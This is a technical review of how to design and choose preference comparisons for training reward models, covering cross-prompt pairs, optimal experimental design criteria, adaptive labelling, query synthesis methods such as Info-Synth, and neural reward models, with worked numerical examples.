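Randomisation slightly reduced accuracy on matched comparisons, by 2.1 points for the adversarial model, probably because the randomised data contained fewer of them. The original data are better if a developer cares only about users judging their own kinds of prompt.

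The researchers present this as a case study of confounding, but the models knew each annotator's aim, so the main problem was missing combinations of aim and prompt. In practice the developer often doesn't know the aim, so the two groups' answers would also be mixed together, as in the example with experts. The synthetic labels are another limitation, because accuracy on mismatched comparisons measures agreement with those labels, not with people.

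### Comparing responses to different prompts

An experimenter can also show an annotator two different prompts, each with its own response, and ask which response is better. The feature difference is then φ(x, y) − φ(x′, y′). Features that depend only on the prompt no longer cancel, because their values can differ between the two prompts.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts can supply directions that same-prompt pairs lack. Suppose a language model adds 50 words per point on every prompt, but gives longer introductions to legal questions. A legal answer with two points has 200 words, and an answer about films with two points has 150. Comparing these unedited answers gives δ = (0, 1), so with a weight of 0.7 on length, 66.8% of annotators prefer the legal answer.

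But annotators may also favour the legal answer because the question seems more important. If that adds 0.4 to its reward, the total difference is 1.1, and 75% of annotators prefer it. An experimenter who ignored the topic would estimate the weight on length at 1.1 instead of 0.7.

Giving each prompt its own intercept removes this bias, but it also removes the new information about length. If the responses to each prompt differ only along (1, 1), adding 1 to the weight on detail and subtracting 1 from the weight on length shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, and changing that prompt's intercept can cancel the shift. In general, when every prompt has an unrestricted intercept, cross-prompt comparisons can make the estimates more precise, but they cannot identify any combination of response weights that same-prompt comparisons of the same responses could not.

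*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues for comparing responses to different prompts, pointing out that the Bradley–Terry model does not require the prompts to be the same. The longer version of this conference paper also proves that, under certain conditions, annotators pick the response with the higher reward at least as often in cross-prompt comparisons as in same-prompt ones. The proof assumes that the reward distributions for different prompts are symmetric and single-peaked, and differ only in centre and spread. Reward differences tend to be larger and easier to judge across prompts because different prompts can have different average rewards.

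For example, suppose the rewards of responses to each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. By their calculation, annotators choose the better of two random responses to the same prompt about 67.5% of the time. If the prompts' average rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, this rises to 72.5% for comparisons between responses to different prompts.

Annotators can give more correct answers without providing more information about the response weights. If the prompts' averages differ only because of terms such as topic, the extra correct answers only show which topics score higher. The larger reward differences also make the answers more predictable, so the average of p(1 − p) falls by about 17%. Cross-prompt comparisons give more information about the response weights only if the response features differ enough to make up for this drop.

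Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that comparing responses to different prompts often trains a better reward model than comparing responses to the same prompt. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons of responses from six language models, with prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. An existing reward model labeled the comparisons, with simulated noise. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses to a new prompt, and the labeling model scored the pick. Training on random cross-prompt pairs led to substantially better picks than training on same-prompt pairs. Because the test compared responses to the same prompt, learning which topics score higher could not by itself have improved the result.

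The advantage of cross-prompt pairs depended on how similar the responses to each prompt were. In one condition, the researchers ranked ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the choices, and training on cross-prompt pairs worked much better. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons had little advantage but did no evident harm. Random same-prompt pairs had reward differences close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so responses to the same prompt probably often lack variety in practice. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, likewise report that allowing cross-prompt pairs made labelling more efficient when an algorithm chose the comparisons.

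Sun and colleagues' evidence comes from a reward model that scores every response on one scale, so it can compare a recipe with tax advice as easily as it compares two recipes. People may find comparisons between unrelated responses strange, or choose according to which question interests them more. A sensible compromise is to compare responses to different prompts on the same topic, where differences due to the prompts alone should be smaller. RPO, a training method that Sun and colleagues discuss, similarly compares responses to identical or similar questions and weights the comparisons by similarity. An experimenter could test the compromise by pairing responses that match on every measured feature but answer different prompts on the same topic. If annotators do not split about evenly, the prompts still differ in some way that affects their choices.

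## Choosing which comparisons to label

Editing responses and varying prompts can produce far more comparisons than annotators have time to judge. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs, so a thousand such prompts give 28,000. Optimal design is the branch of statistics for dividing a fixed number of observations among candidates to make estimates as precise as possible. Here the observations are labels, and the candidates are a fixed pool of comparisons whose feature differences the experimenter has already measured.

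### What one label contributes

Let y = 1 if an annotator prefers the first response and y = 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probability of the answer is y(w·δ) − log(1 + e^(w·δ)), and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)δ. At the true weights this slope averages zero and has covariance p(1 − p)δδᵀ, which is the information in one label. If comparison i receives nᵢ labels, the information matrix is

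M = Σᵢ nᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ,

and M⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The experimenter controls only the nᵢ.

With a single feature, the information in a label is p(1 − p)δ². A larger difference helps because δ enters as a square. But it also makes the choice more predictable, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for an even split to 0.01 when 99% of annotators agree. Suppose a supporting point is worth 0.3, and the two responses differ only in how many points they make:

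| Difference in supporting points | Prefer the more detailed response | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 77% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 92% | 4.9 |
| 16 | 99% | 2.1 |

With z = wδ, the information is z²p(1 − p)/w². This is largest when z·tanh(z/2) = 2, or z ≈ 2.4, where about 92% of annotators agree. A label on a pair that differs by eight points gives as much information as twenty labels on a pair that differs by one, if annotators value the eighth point as much as the first. This assumption is strong, so a cautious experimenter would also use smaller differences.

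Near-ties are not always the best comparisons to label. Labeling only exact ties would fail, because their feature differences are all orthogonal to w and so cannot span the feature space.

### Three measures of precision

With several features, an allocation can improve the estimate of one weight and worsen another. The experimenter needs a single number to minimise, and statisticians commonly use one of these:

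- D-optimality minimises the determinant of M⁻¹, which determines the volume of the confidence region for the weights.
- A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, the sum of the variances of the weights.
- E-optimality minimises the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹, the variance in the direction the data estimate worst.

Changing the units of the features multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor, so it doesn't affect D-optimality, but it does affect the other two criteria. If the experimenter measured length in single words instead of units of 50 words, the variance of the length weight would be 2,500 times smaller, and an A-optimal design would use hardly any labels to estimate that weight.

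### Changing one feature or two

Suppose the experimenter can afford n labels and is considering two designs. Design A gives half of them to pairs with δ = (1, 1) and half to pairs with δ = (1, −1), so both features differ in every pair. Design B gives half to (1, 0) and half to (0, 1), changing one feature at a time. (The letters have nothing to do with A-optimality.)

Design B estimates each weight directly from n/2 labels, so the variance of the first weight is 2/(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the preference probability for (1, 0). Design A estimates the sum w₁ + w₂ from one half of the labels and the difference w₁ − w₂ from the other. The first weight is half the total of these two estimates, so its variance is

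(1/2n) × [1/(p₊(1 − p₊)) + 1/(p₋(1 − p₋))],

where p₊ and p₋ are the preference probabilities for (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| True weights | Prefer first, δ = (1, 1) | Prefer first, δ = (1, 0) | n × variance, design A | n × variance, design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 73% | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| (3, 3) | 99.8% | 95% | 205 | 44 |

When both weights are zero, design A needs half as many labels as changing one feature at a time, because each label provides information about both weights. Changing one feature at a time is easier to interpret, however. When the weights are (3, 3), design A needs more labels than the other design. Only one annotator in 400 would choose a response with less of both features, so the half of design A's labels spent on that comparison provide almost no information. Even with the best split, which gives that comparison 91% of the labels,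 design A has a variance of 122/n.

When the two weights are equal, the designs have the same variance at weights of about 1.53, where 96% of annotators prefer the response with more of both features. Most examples in this report are far less extreme. With weights of 0.3 on detail and 0.7 on length, n times the variance is 4.6 for both weights under design A, compared with 8.2 for detail and 9.0 for length under design B.

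The variance formula is unreliable at (3, 3). With 1,000 labels, there is a 29% chance that all 500 annotators who judge the (1, 1) pair agree, in which case design A has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

The choice of criterion matters too. At (3, 3), D-optimality ranks the designs in the opposite order from the other two:

| Measure at w = (3, 3) | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the confidence region, relative to design B (D-optimality) | 0.91 | 1 |
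| n × sum of the variances (A-optimality) | 409 | 89 |
| n × variance in the worst direction (E-optimality) | 405 | 44 |

Design A's confidence region is a long, thin ellipse. Its area is slightly smaller because the design estimates w₁ − w₂ very precisely, even though it hardly constrains w₁ + w₂. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) recommends D-optimality for reward models because it encourages information in every direction, and a poor estimate in any direction could lead to wrong rankings. D-optimality does rule out designs that give no information in some direction, but an experimenter worried about the worst direction should also check the largest eigenvalue.

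The best design thus depends on the weights, which the experiment is supposed to estimate. One response is to leave them out of the calculation.

### Designs that ignore how close each choice is

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) both choose all the comparisons before collecting any labels. This suits how developers usually work, since sending annotators one large batch is easier than waiting for each answer before choosing the next question. Both papers assume a linear reward with known features and replace the information matrix with Σ nᵢδᵢδᵢᵀ, which omits the factor p(1 − p).

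Scheid and colleagues rely on a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960, which shows that the allocation of labels that minimizes the largest uncertainty in predicted reward difference across the pool of comparisons is also D-optimal. They find this allocation approximately with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which starts from an even spread and repeatedly moves labels towards the comparison with the most uncertain prediction. After annotators judge the chosen pairs, a single maximum likelihood fit gives the weights.

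Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem from pairs to longer lists of answers, which annotators rank. In their example of how random selection can be inefficient, only one item in the pool provides information about one of the features. A similar case in the running example is a pool of 1,000 pairs in which 999 have δ = (1, 1) and one has δ = (1, 0). If the experimenter distributes 1,000 labels at random, the exceptional pair gets one on average. A D-optimal design gives it 500, which reduces the standard error of the weight on detail from about 2 to 0.09.

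The theorem also implies that some optimal design uses at most k(k + 1)/2 distinct comparisons, where k is the number of features. With ten features that is 55 pairs, however large the pool. Using so few pairs is convenient but risky, because pairs also differ in ways nobody has measured. Suppose these unmeasured differences shift the reward difference between two responses by a random amount that varies from pair to pair. If 500 people judge the same pair, they all see the same shift, and it stays in the estimate. If they judge 500 different pairs with the same δ, the shifts mostly average out. The optimality criteria treat these two cases as equal because they depend only on δ, so an experimenter should spread the labels planned for each pair over many pairs with a similar δ.

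Omitting p(1 − p) can increase the number of labels needed. If the pool contains all four differences from the earlier example, both methods choose design A whatever the weights. When the weights are (3, 3), design A needs 4.6 times as many labels as design B for the same precision. But both papers limit this increase by assuming that the feature vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1. This keeps w·δ between −2 and 2 and the preference probability between 12% and 88%. Within that range p(1 − p) varies by a factor of 2.4, so omitting it can't increase the required labels by more than that factor. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and found no empirical benefit for pairs. The simplification therefore seems reasonable when most choices are fairly close, but poor when many are one-sided.

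Scheid and colleagues measure success by regret, the most reward that can be lost on any prompt by picking the response that the fitted model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. They prove that with T labels the regret is at most of order k/√T, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their upper bound is too loose to show how many labels are needed in practice. Under their assumptions regret can never exceed 2, and with ten features the bound does not fall below 2 until there are more than 400,000 labels. They also show that the whole pool has to be available in advance. If sets of responses arrive one at a time and the experimenter must choose a pair from each before seeing the next, there are sequences on which every method fails.

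Mukherjee and colleagues prove a similar bound on prediction error and test their method, Dope, in simulations. One test used 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset, each with two answers, and 36 features built from text embeddings. They fitted a preference model to the recorded choices and used it to generate new ones. With 300 labels, Dope ranked the answers as accurately as the closest alternatives did with 1,000. On another dataset, with five answers to each question and 100 features, it needed 150 labels where the next best method needed 500. These are large reductions, but the simulated annotators followed exactly the model that Dope assumes.

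### Updating the design as labels arrive

Liu, Shi and Sun keep p(1 − p) and estimate it during data collection. Their algorithm first fits the weights to a varied set of labelled comparisons. It then uses the fitted weights to calculate how much each remaining candidate would increase the determinant of the information matrix, requests a label for the candidate with the largest increase, and refits. A faster version selects a batch of comparisons between refits. In the example, if a few early answers showed that nearly everyone prefers the response with more of both features, the calculated value of that pair would fall.

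The method also chooses who judges each comparison. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a consistency parameter b for each topic, so that the preference probability is σ(b·w·δ) and a label contributes b²p(1 − p)δδᵀ. They prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. When the reward difference is 3, for example, a label from an annotator with b = 1 contributes 0.045δδᵀ, but one from an annotator with b = 2 contributes only 0.010δδᵀ, because their answer is almost certain in advance. For a nearly tied pair, the annotator with b = 2 is four times as informative, so the most consistent annotators are best used on close comparisons.

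If the features and consistency parameters are known and the weights identifiable, the estimates approach the precision of the D-optimal design for the true weights as labels accumulate. Consistency parameters are not known in practice, and Liu and colleagues estimate them from earlier preference data. They report better reward estimates than existing methods on data from Anthropic, UltraFeedback and PRISM. The guarantee is asymptotic, though, and a poor initial estimate can misdirect the early selections. (An experimenter can also average over many plausible weights instead of relying on one estimate, as Bayesian methods do.)

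### When only the preferred response matters

A developer may need to know only which response people prefer in each pair, not by how much. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimality is the wrong criterion in that case. Suppose one pair's reward difference has a confidence interval from 1 to 5 and another's runs from −0.5 to 0.7. The first interval is wider, but it already shows which response is better. The second includes zero, so that pair should be labeled next.

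With the true weights known, their ideal allocation minimises the largest value, over all pairs in the pool, of

δᵀM⁻¹δ / (w·δ)².

The numerator is the variance of the predicted reward difference, and dividing by the squared difference gives more importance to near-ties. Since the weights are unknown, Zhao and Jun propose two algorithms. One works in rounds, updating its estimate and dropping pairs whose preferred response has become clear. At the end, annotators judge all the selected comparisons again, because the proof requires labels that did not influence which pairs were selected. With high probability, the final model predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair. The main term in the number of labels needed is close to a lower bound for any method, up to logarithms and a constant that grows as choices become more one-sided.

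The other algorithm is simpler. It always labels the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero, meaning the pair with the largest half-width minus absolute estimated reward difference. Zhao and Jun compare it with choosing the widest interval in a case with k features and k pairs, where each pair differs in a different feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing the widest interval spreads labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs about k/ε² labels, while the simpler algorithm needs about k + 1/ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 110 labels.

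But this saving comes from estimating the large weights less precisely. The method stops labelling a pair once its sign is clear, so a weight of 1 ends up with a standard error about ten times that of a weight of 0.1. This allocation works well for predicting choices in the pool but poorly for measuring every weight with equal precision.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on recorded human choices from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They fitted linear weights to embeddings from Gemma 2, a small language model, and labelled pairs in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the simpler algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early but improved little later, while choosing the pairs estimated to be closest to ties started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used each fitted model to choose the best of eight new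 responses to 1,000 prompts, with two existing reward models as judges. The simpler algorithm again performed best, but its advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller and some confidence intervals included zero.

Choosing pairs with nearly tied rewards is useful only if their feature differences are also spread out. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, the 40 hardest pairs had small reward differences and shared the same second direction of variation. Selecting the closest ties concentrated labels on those pairs and left most other directions with few, so it established the preferred response in far fewer pairs than the other methods did.

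### Judging a design by the trained model

Developers usually collect preferences to improve a language model, and for that purpose an error in the weights matters only if it changes the model's responses. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore judge a design by the trained model's expected reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

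Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If the trained model exactly maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, the reward difference between two responses equals the penalty strength τ times the log of the factor by which training changed the odds of one response relative to the other. DPO fits these implied reward differences to annotators' choices by maximum likelihood.

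Let e be the error in the estimated weights, and let C be the covariance of the features among the best possible model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For small errors, the loss in quality is roughly proportional to eᵀCe. Averaging over the noise in the labels gives

expected loss ∝ trace(C M⁻¹).

If C is the identity matrix, this is A-optimality. Otherwise it gives more importance to directions in which the model's responses vary a lot. Han and colleagues simplify M by omitting p(1 − p), which changes their bounds only by a constant factor when rewards are bounded. Under their assumptions, they prove that this quantity determines the loss for DPO up to constants, and that no other way of estimating the weights from the same comparisons can reduce that loss by more than a constant factor.

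To see how this differs from recovering the weights, suppose that among the trained model's responses, supporting detail has a variance of 1 and length has a variance of only 0.01. The two are uncorrelated, and all the choices are about equally close. The experimenter can label pairs with δ = (1, 0) or δ = (0, 1).

| Labels on detail, length | Expected loss of the trained model | Variance of the weight on length |
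|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 91%, 9% | 0.60 | 5.5 |

Both columns are relative to the equal split. The second allocation is best for the trained model and reduces its expected loss by 40%, but it makes the variance of the weight on length 5.5 times larger. This matters little to the developer because the responses the model chooses between rarely differ much in length. The equal split is better for a researcher who wants to know how much people value length, or for a developer who plans to reuse the reward for another model whose responses vary more in length. The allocation that most reduces the model's expected loss is also the best one for estimating the weights when C gives every direction about equal importance.

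The design depends on the best possible model, which is unknown, so Han and colleagues substitute the original model's responses. They prove that this worsens the result by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far the original model is from the best one. The substitution is safest when training changes the model only slightly. If a formerly rare kind of response, such as a padded answer, becomes common during training, the original responses will understate the importance of the feature that distinguishes it.

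In simulations, the design based on the original model performed almost as well as one based on the true optimum, and better than random selection. Choosing responses in proportion to the original model's probabilities did badly, because comparing the most probable responses is not necessarily informative. Han and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 175 comparisons. In one test they selected 175 prompts from 1,000, and in another they selected one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and drift than arbitrary choices.

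They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on 50% and on 60% of 160,800 recorded preferences from Anthropic's data. GPT-4.1 rated responses from the models trained on selected pairs as better more often, at each of three levels of output randomness. These results are encouraging for selection in general. But the language-model experiments compared selected pairs with arbitrary ones, not with a D-optimal selection, so they don't show how much is gained by choosing pairs to improve the trained model instead of the estimates of the weights.

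Good weight estimates do not immediately produce good choices. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the error in the weights decreased as labels accumulated, but the policy of picking the response with the highest estimated reward did not improve over the range they tested. The highest estimate is often an overestimate. They instead use a cautious policy that maximises the lowest reward consistent with the confidence region. With a linear reward, picking the highest estimate must eventually improve too, because its loss cannot exceed the length of the weight error vector times the largest feature difference.

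### What a pool cannot provide

Every method here allocates labels to existing comparisons, so the rank condition still applies. No allocation can identify the part of w orthogonal to every feature difference in the pool. For example, if every pair has δ proportional to (1, 1), a well-chosen design can estimate w₁ + w₂ more precisely than a random one, but neither provides any information about w₁ − w₂.

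A poor allocation of labels can cause the same failure even when the pool is adequate. Zhao and Jun show that if the pool spans the feature space but the labelled comparisons don't, some other weights give identical answer probabilities for every labelled comparison but reverse the preference in an unlabelled one. Moving some labels to the missing direction solves that problem. If the pool doesn't span the space, all weights that fit the labelled directions still give the same predictions for every pair in the pool, but their predictions can differ for new responses, including those the model produces after training.

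Numerical fixes for a singular information matrix can hide a direction that is missing from the pool. Han and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions the pool spans. This is valid for their theory, which treats the rest of w as fixed, but the criterion then treats a direction nobody can estimate as if it had no uncertainty. Liu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix at the start of data collection to keep the determinant positive. They remove it once the labels span the space, but labels from a pool with a missing direction would never do so. An experimenter can detect a missing direction by calculating the rank and smallest eigenvalue of Σ δᵢδᵢᵀ for the whole pool before paying for any labels.

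A pool that barely spans the space is not much better. Suppose each pair differs by one supporting point, which adds 50 words in some pairs and 45 in others, so the differences in detail and length are (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, estimating the weight on detail with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 180,000 labels, even with the best possible allocation. With edited pairs that have δ = (1, 0), it would take about 410.

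## Constructing the next query from earlier answers

A pool may contain no comparison that separates two weights well. An experimenter who can make new comparisons can use the answers collected so far to choose the next one.

The procedure starts with a prior probability distribution over the weights w. The experimenter calculates how much the answer to each possible comparison should reveal about w, and shows an annotator the most informative one. If the annotator prefers the first response, the experimenter multiplies the probability of each w by σ(w·δ), and otherwise by 1 − σ(w·δ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The experimenter then uses the updated distribution to choose the next comparison.

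This procedure comes from robotics. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses it to learn how people want a car to drive. The paper reports that early versions chose the question that would rule out the largest volume of candidate weights, and that later versions did better by maximising the information in the answer.

### Information gain

The information that an answer y should provide about w is their mutual information,

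I(w; y | δ) = H(y | δ) − E[H(y | w, δ)],

where the average is over the current distribution of w. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 1 bit for an even split and zero for a certain answer. The first term favours questions whose answers we can't predict now. The second penalises questions whose answers would still be unpredictable if we knew the weights, because that part of the uncertainty is only noise. In practice, software draws perhaps a hundred weightings from the distribution and calculates the answer probability under each. The information gain is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the entropies.

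Suppose a large passive sample has shown that w₁ + w₂ is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but provides little information about w₁ − w₂, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As before, the features are supporting points and length in units of 50 words.

| Comparison | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Expected entropy given w | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical responses, δ = (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
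| Ordinary pair, δ = (1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Features opposed, δ = (1, −1) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Features strongly opposed, δ = (4, −4) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The next query should therefore compare responses that trade the features off against each other. Even a small trade-off, one more point in 50 fewer words, is nearly a hundred times as informative as another ordinary pair. Without the second term, the score would be the entropy of the answer alone, and two identical responses (first row) would look as useful as the opposed pairs.

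If an annotator sees the (1, −1) pair and rejects the more detailed response, the mean of w₁ − w₂ moves from 0 to −0.41 and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.91. One answer settles little. If the true weights are 0.3 and 0.7, a hundred answers would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2. After about 500, an ordinary pair would be as informative as this one, and the procedure would begin to use both. (Once the distribution is narrow, the most informative label is also the one that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, as D-optimality recommends.)

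The last row of the table is consistent with the earlier result that information peaks when about 92% of annotators agree, because that result assumed the weight was roughly known. Here we don't know the sign of w₁ − w₂, and an extreme pair would reveal it almost immediately. The information gain keeps rising towards 1 bit as the pair becomes more extreme, because nothing in the Bradley–Terry model makes an extreme pair hard to judge.

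An algorithm that relies on the model may therefore generate strange queries. In Katz and colleagues' driving simulator, maximising information gain produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would be informative about collisions and lane-keeping, but neither option is realistic.

### Info-Synth

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) try to prevent extreme questions by changing the noise model. Their method, Info-Synth, calculates the best query directly instead of scoring every pair in a pool.

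In the ideal-point model, which dates from 1950, each person has a favourite combination of features, u, and tends to prefer whichever item is closer to it. In the linear model, by contrast, people who like supporting detail always want more of it. The ideal-point reward is −k‖φ(x, y) − u‖², where k measures the person's consistency. This extends the earlier quadratic reward for length to several features, so it is linear in the features and their squares. The answer therefore depends on where the two items lie as well as on δ.

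Nadagouda and colleagues then make the noise grow with distance from the ideal. If the items' squared distances from u are B and A, their "confidence-aware" model says that a person prefers the first item with probability

σ((A − B) / (σ₀√(A² + B²))),

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Only the ratio of the distances matters. With σ₀ = 0.3 and an ideal length of 150 words, 92% of people would prefer 170 words to 190, but only 52% would prefer 1,150 words to 1,170. With constant noise the second choice would be much easier than the first, because the squared distances differ by 34 times as much.

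This seems reasonable for two responses that are both far too long. Nadagouda and colleagues go further and say that any two very dissimilar items are hard to compare, but their formula doesn't imply this. Under the formula, a choice is hard only when both items are about equally far from the ideal. A 150-word response would beat a 10,000-word one about 97% of the time, close to the highest rate the formula allows. They also don't test experimentally whether the new noise model describes people's answers better than constant noise does.

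Info-Synth approximates the current distribution of u by a normal distribution with mean μ and places the two items symmetrically about the mean, at μ + rv and μ − rv. The predicted answer is therefore an even split, which gives the first term of the mutual information its maximum of 1 bit. The direction v is the principal eigenvector of the covariance matrix, along which u is most uncertain. A one-dimensional search then finds the r that minimises the expected entropy of the answer given u. This r is roughly the square root of the total variance, so the two items move closer together as the estimate improves.

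Suppose the best guess is that a user wants five supporting points in 200 words. The main uncertainty is whether they would prefer more points in fewer words or fewer points in more words, and the variance in that direction is 2. Then r is about 1.4, and Info-Synth generates a choice between six points in 150 words and four points in 250.

With linear weights, δ alone has to produce both an even split and a test of the most uncertain direction. An even split requires δ to be at right angles to the mean weights, which can rule out the most uncertain direction. The ideal-point model avoids this conflict because the midpoint and direction can be chosen separately. However, Info-Synth optimises the two terms one after the other, which doesn't guarantee the largest possible difference between them.

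If only certain items are available, the experimenter must find a real pair close to the ideal one. Taking the nearest item to each ideal point can fail, because two small errors may turn the pair in an uninformative direction. Nadagouda and colleagues propose two alternatives, which both shortlist pairs and calculate the exact information gain only for those.

- Pair M-dist uses the curvature of the information gain around the ideal pair to estimate how much information each real pair would lose. An error in a direction that hardly affects the information counts for little.
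- Pair Opt-dist is cheaper when there are many features. It adds a penalty for a midpoint away from μ to a penalty for a difference other than 2rv, and their settings give the midpoint more importance.

### What Info-Synth achieved

In simulations with four features, Info-Synth located the user's ideal point more accurately than random queries did. It also beat an earlier synthesis method when answers were fairly noisy, but the two performed almost equally when there was little noise. The earlier method was not designed for this noise model, as Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge. Info-Synth also did better than choosing the most informative pair from a pool of 500 items, so being able to create new items helped. The simulated users answered according to the model that Info-Synth assumes.

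With ten features and a fixed set of items, Pair M-dist was as accurate as an exhaustive search and took less time. A simpler shortlist based on nearest neighbours did equally well with 500 items but stopped improving when there were only 100 items, presumably because good substitutes were harder to find.

For text, the researchers used recorded human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A small language model turned each post and summary into an embedding, which they reduced to 128 coordinates. They tried to predict the choices of three people, who had each judged between 837 and 1,874 pairs. Pair Opt-dist predicted these choices about as well as an exhaustive search and selected queries much faster, which saves computing time but does not reduce the number of labels needed from annotators. The 128 coordinates do not correspond to named qualities, so a developer could not use the learned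 weights to see how much anyone values detail or length.

The robot test suits the method better because the experimenter can directly enter the parameter values that Info-Synth generates. Each query consisted of two settings for the three parameters that control how strongly a simulated wheeled robot corrects errors in its position and heading. The simulator ran both settings, and an automated judge usually preferred the one that followed the path more closely. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment, although choosing queries from a pool was sometimes nearly as good.

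### Questions about neglected features

The algorithm calculates information gain from its current distribution over w. If earlier data gave a confident but wrong estimate of a weight, the calculated gain from asking about that weight will be low. *Asking Smarter Questions* addresses this problem for robots that have already learned from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup level but ignore how close it passes to a laptop. The demonstrations then give a misleading weight on distance from the laptop, which the paper calls an underspecified feature.

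An earlier method identifies such features from the demonstrations, and a language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then revises its distribution in three ways:

- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps the existing estimates.
- For underspecified features, it discards the estimates and makes the distribution flat.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the weights near zero.

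Most of the uncertainty is now in the underspecified weights, so maximizing information gain selects trajectories that differ in those features without further instruction. The same revision could help after a passive sample. In the earlier example where the model omitted length, 100,000 labels gave a precise but wrong estimate of 0.91 for a weight whose true value was 0.3. An experimenter who later measures length should not start from that estimate. However, if the language model wrongly treats a feature as irrelevant, the robot will rarely ask about it and may not discover the mistake.

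The method can also tell people what to attend to, with a message such as "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories". To allow for this, the paper multiplies each weight by an attention factor β that can change from one query to the next, so the preference probability becomes

σ(β₁w₁δ₁ + β₂w₂δ₂ + …).

Without a message, all the factors are equal. With one, they are zero for every feature the message doesn't name. The robot assumes these factors because each answer depends on β and w only through their product, so it can't be used to separate attention from value. A mistaken assumption can badly distort the weights. If annotators were told to judge only detail but still weighed length as usual, the robot would infer a weight of 1 on detail instead of 0.3 from ordinary (1, 1) pairs.

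The simulations used two tasks, each with four relevant features and four distractors. The researchers measured the true reward of the robot's highest-rated trajectories. The revised distribution did 13.0% better than standard active learning after five queries and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and underspecified features. The largest gain in any one combination was 30.8%, after four queries.

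Messages had mixed effects in simulation. When one feature was underspecified, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. The researchers attribute the decline to the guided answers, which gave no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. This is a serious drawback for learning relative weights, and the researchers suggest widening people's attention as the uncertainty falls.

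In a study with 12 people, the revised distribution and the messages each improved the learned reward after ten queries, and combining them improved it most. The messages also made the questions easier to answer. But, as in the mushroom experiment, the researchers told participants what to value. They also gave the method the correct list of underspecified features. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

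### Neural reward models

The methods described so far track a distribution over a modest number of weights. A neural reward model has thousands of parameters or more, and the covariance matrix grows with the square of that number. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the problem by restricting how the network can change.

The method first trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, recording its parameters along the way, and extracts 200 main directions in which they change. It then writes the parameters as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the result of the initial training, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z says how far to move along each. It keeps a normal distribution over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the Bradley–Terry probability by a straight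 line near the current estimate. It can then draw 100 networks from the distribution and calculate information gain as before.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with small networks. Each run chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs, with simulated answers. The method predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives. It took 12 minutes, compared with 355 and 780 for the two slowest alternatives.

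However, choosing informative queries hardly helped the new method. On the researchers' summary measure of predictive performance, active selection beat random selection by only 0.01 (p = 0.077), and they conclude that it didn't outperform random selection. Active selection improved an ensemble of separately trained networks by 0.12, but the new method still beat that ensemble by 0.05. The gain therefore came mainly from how the method learned from the answers rather than from how it chose queries.

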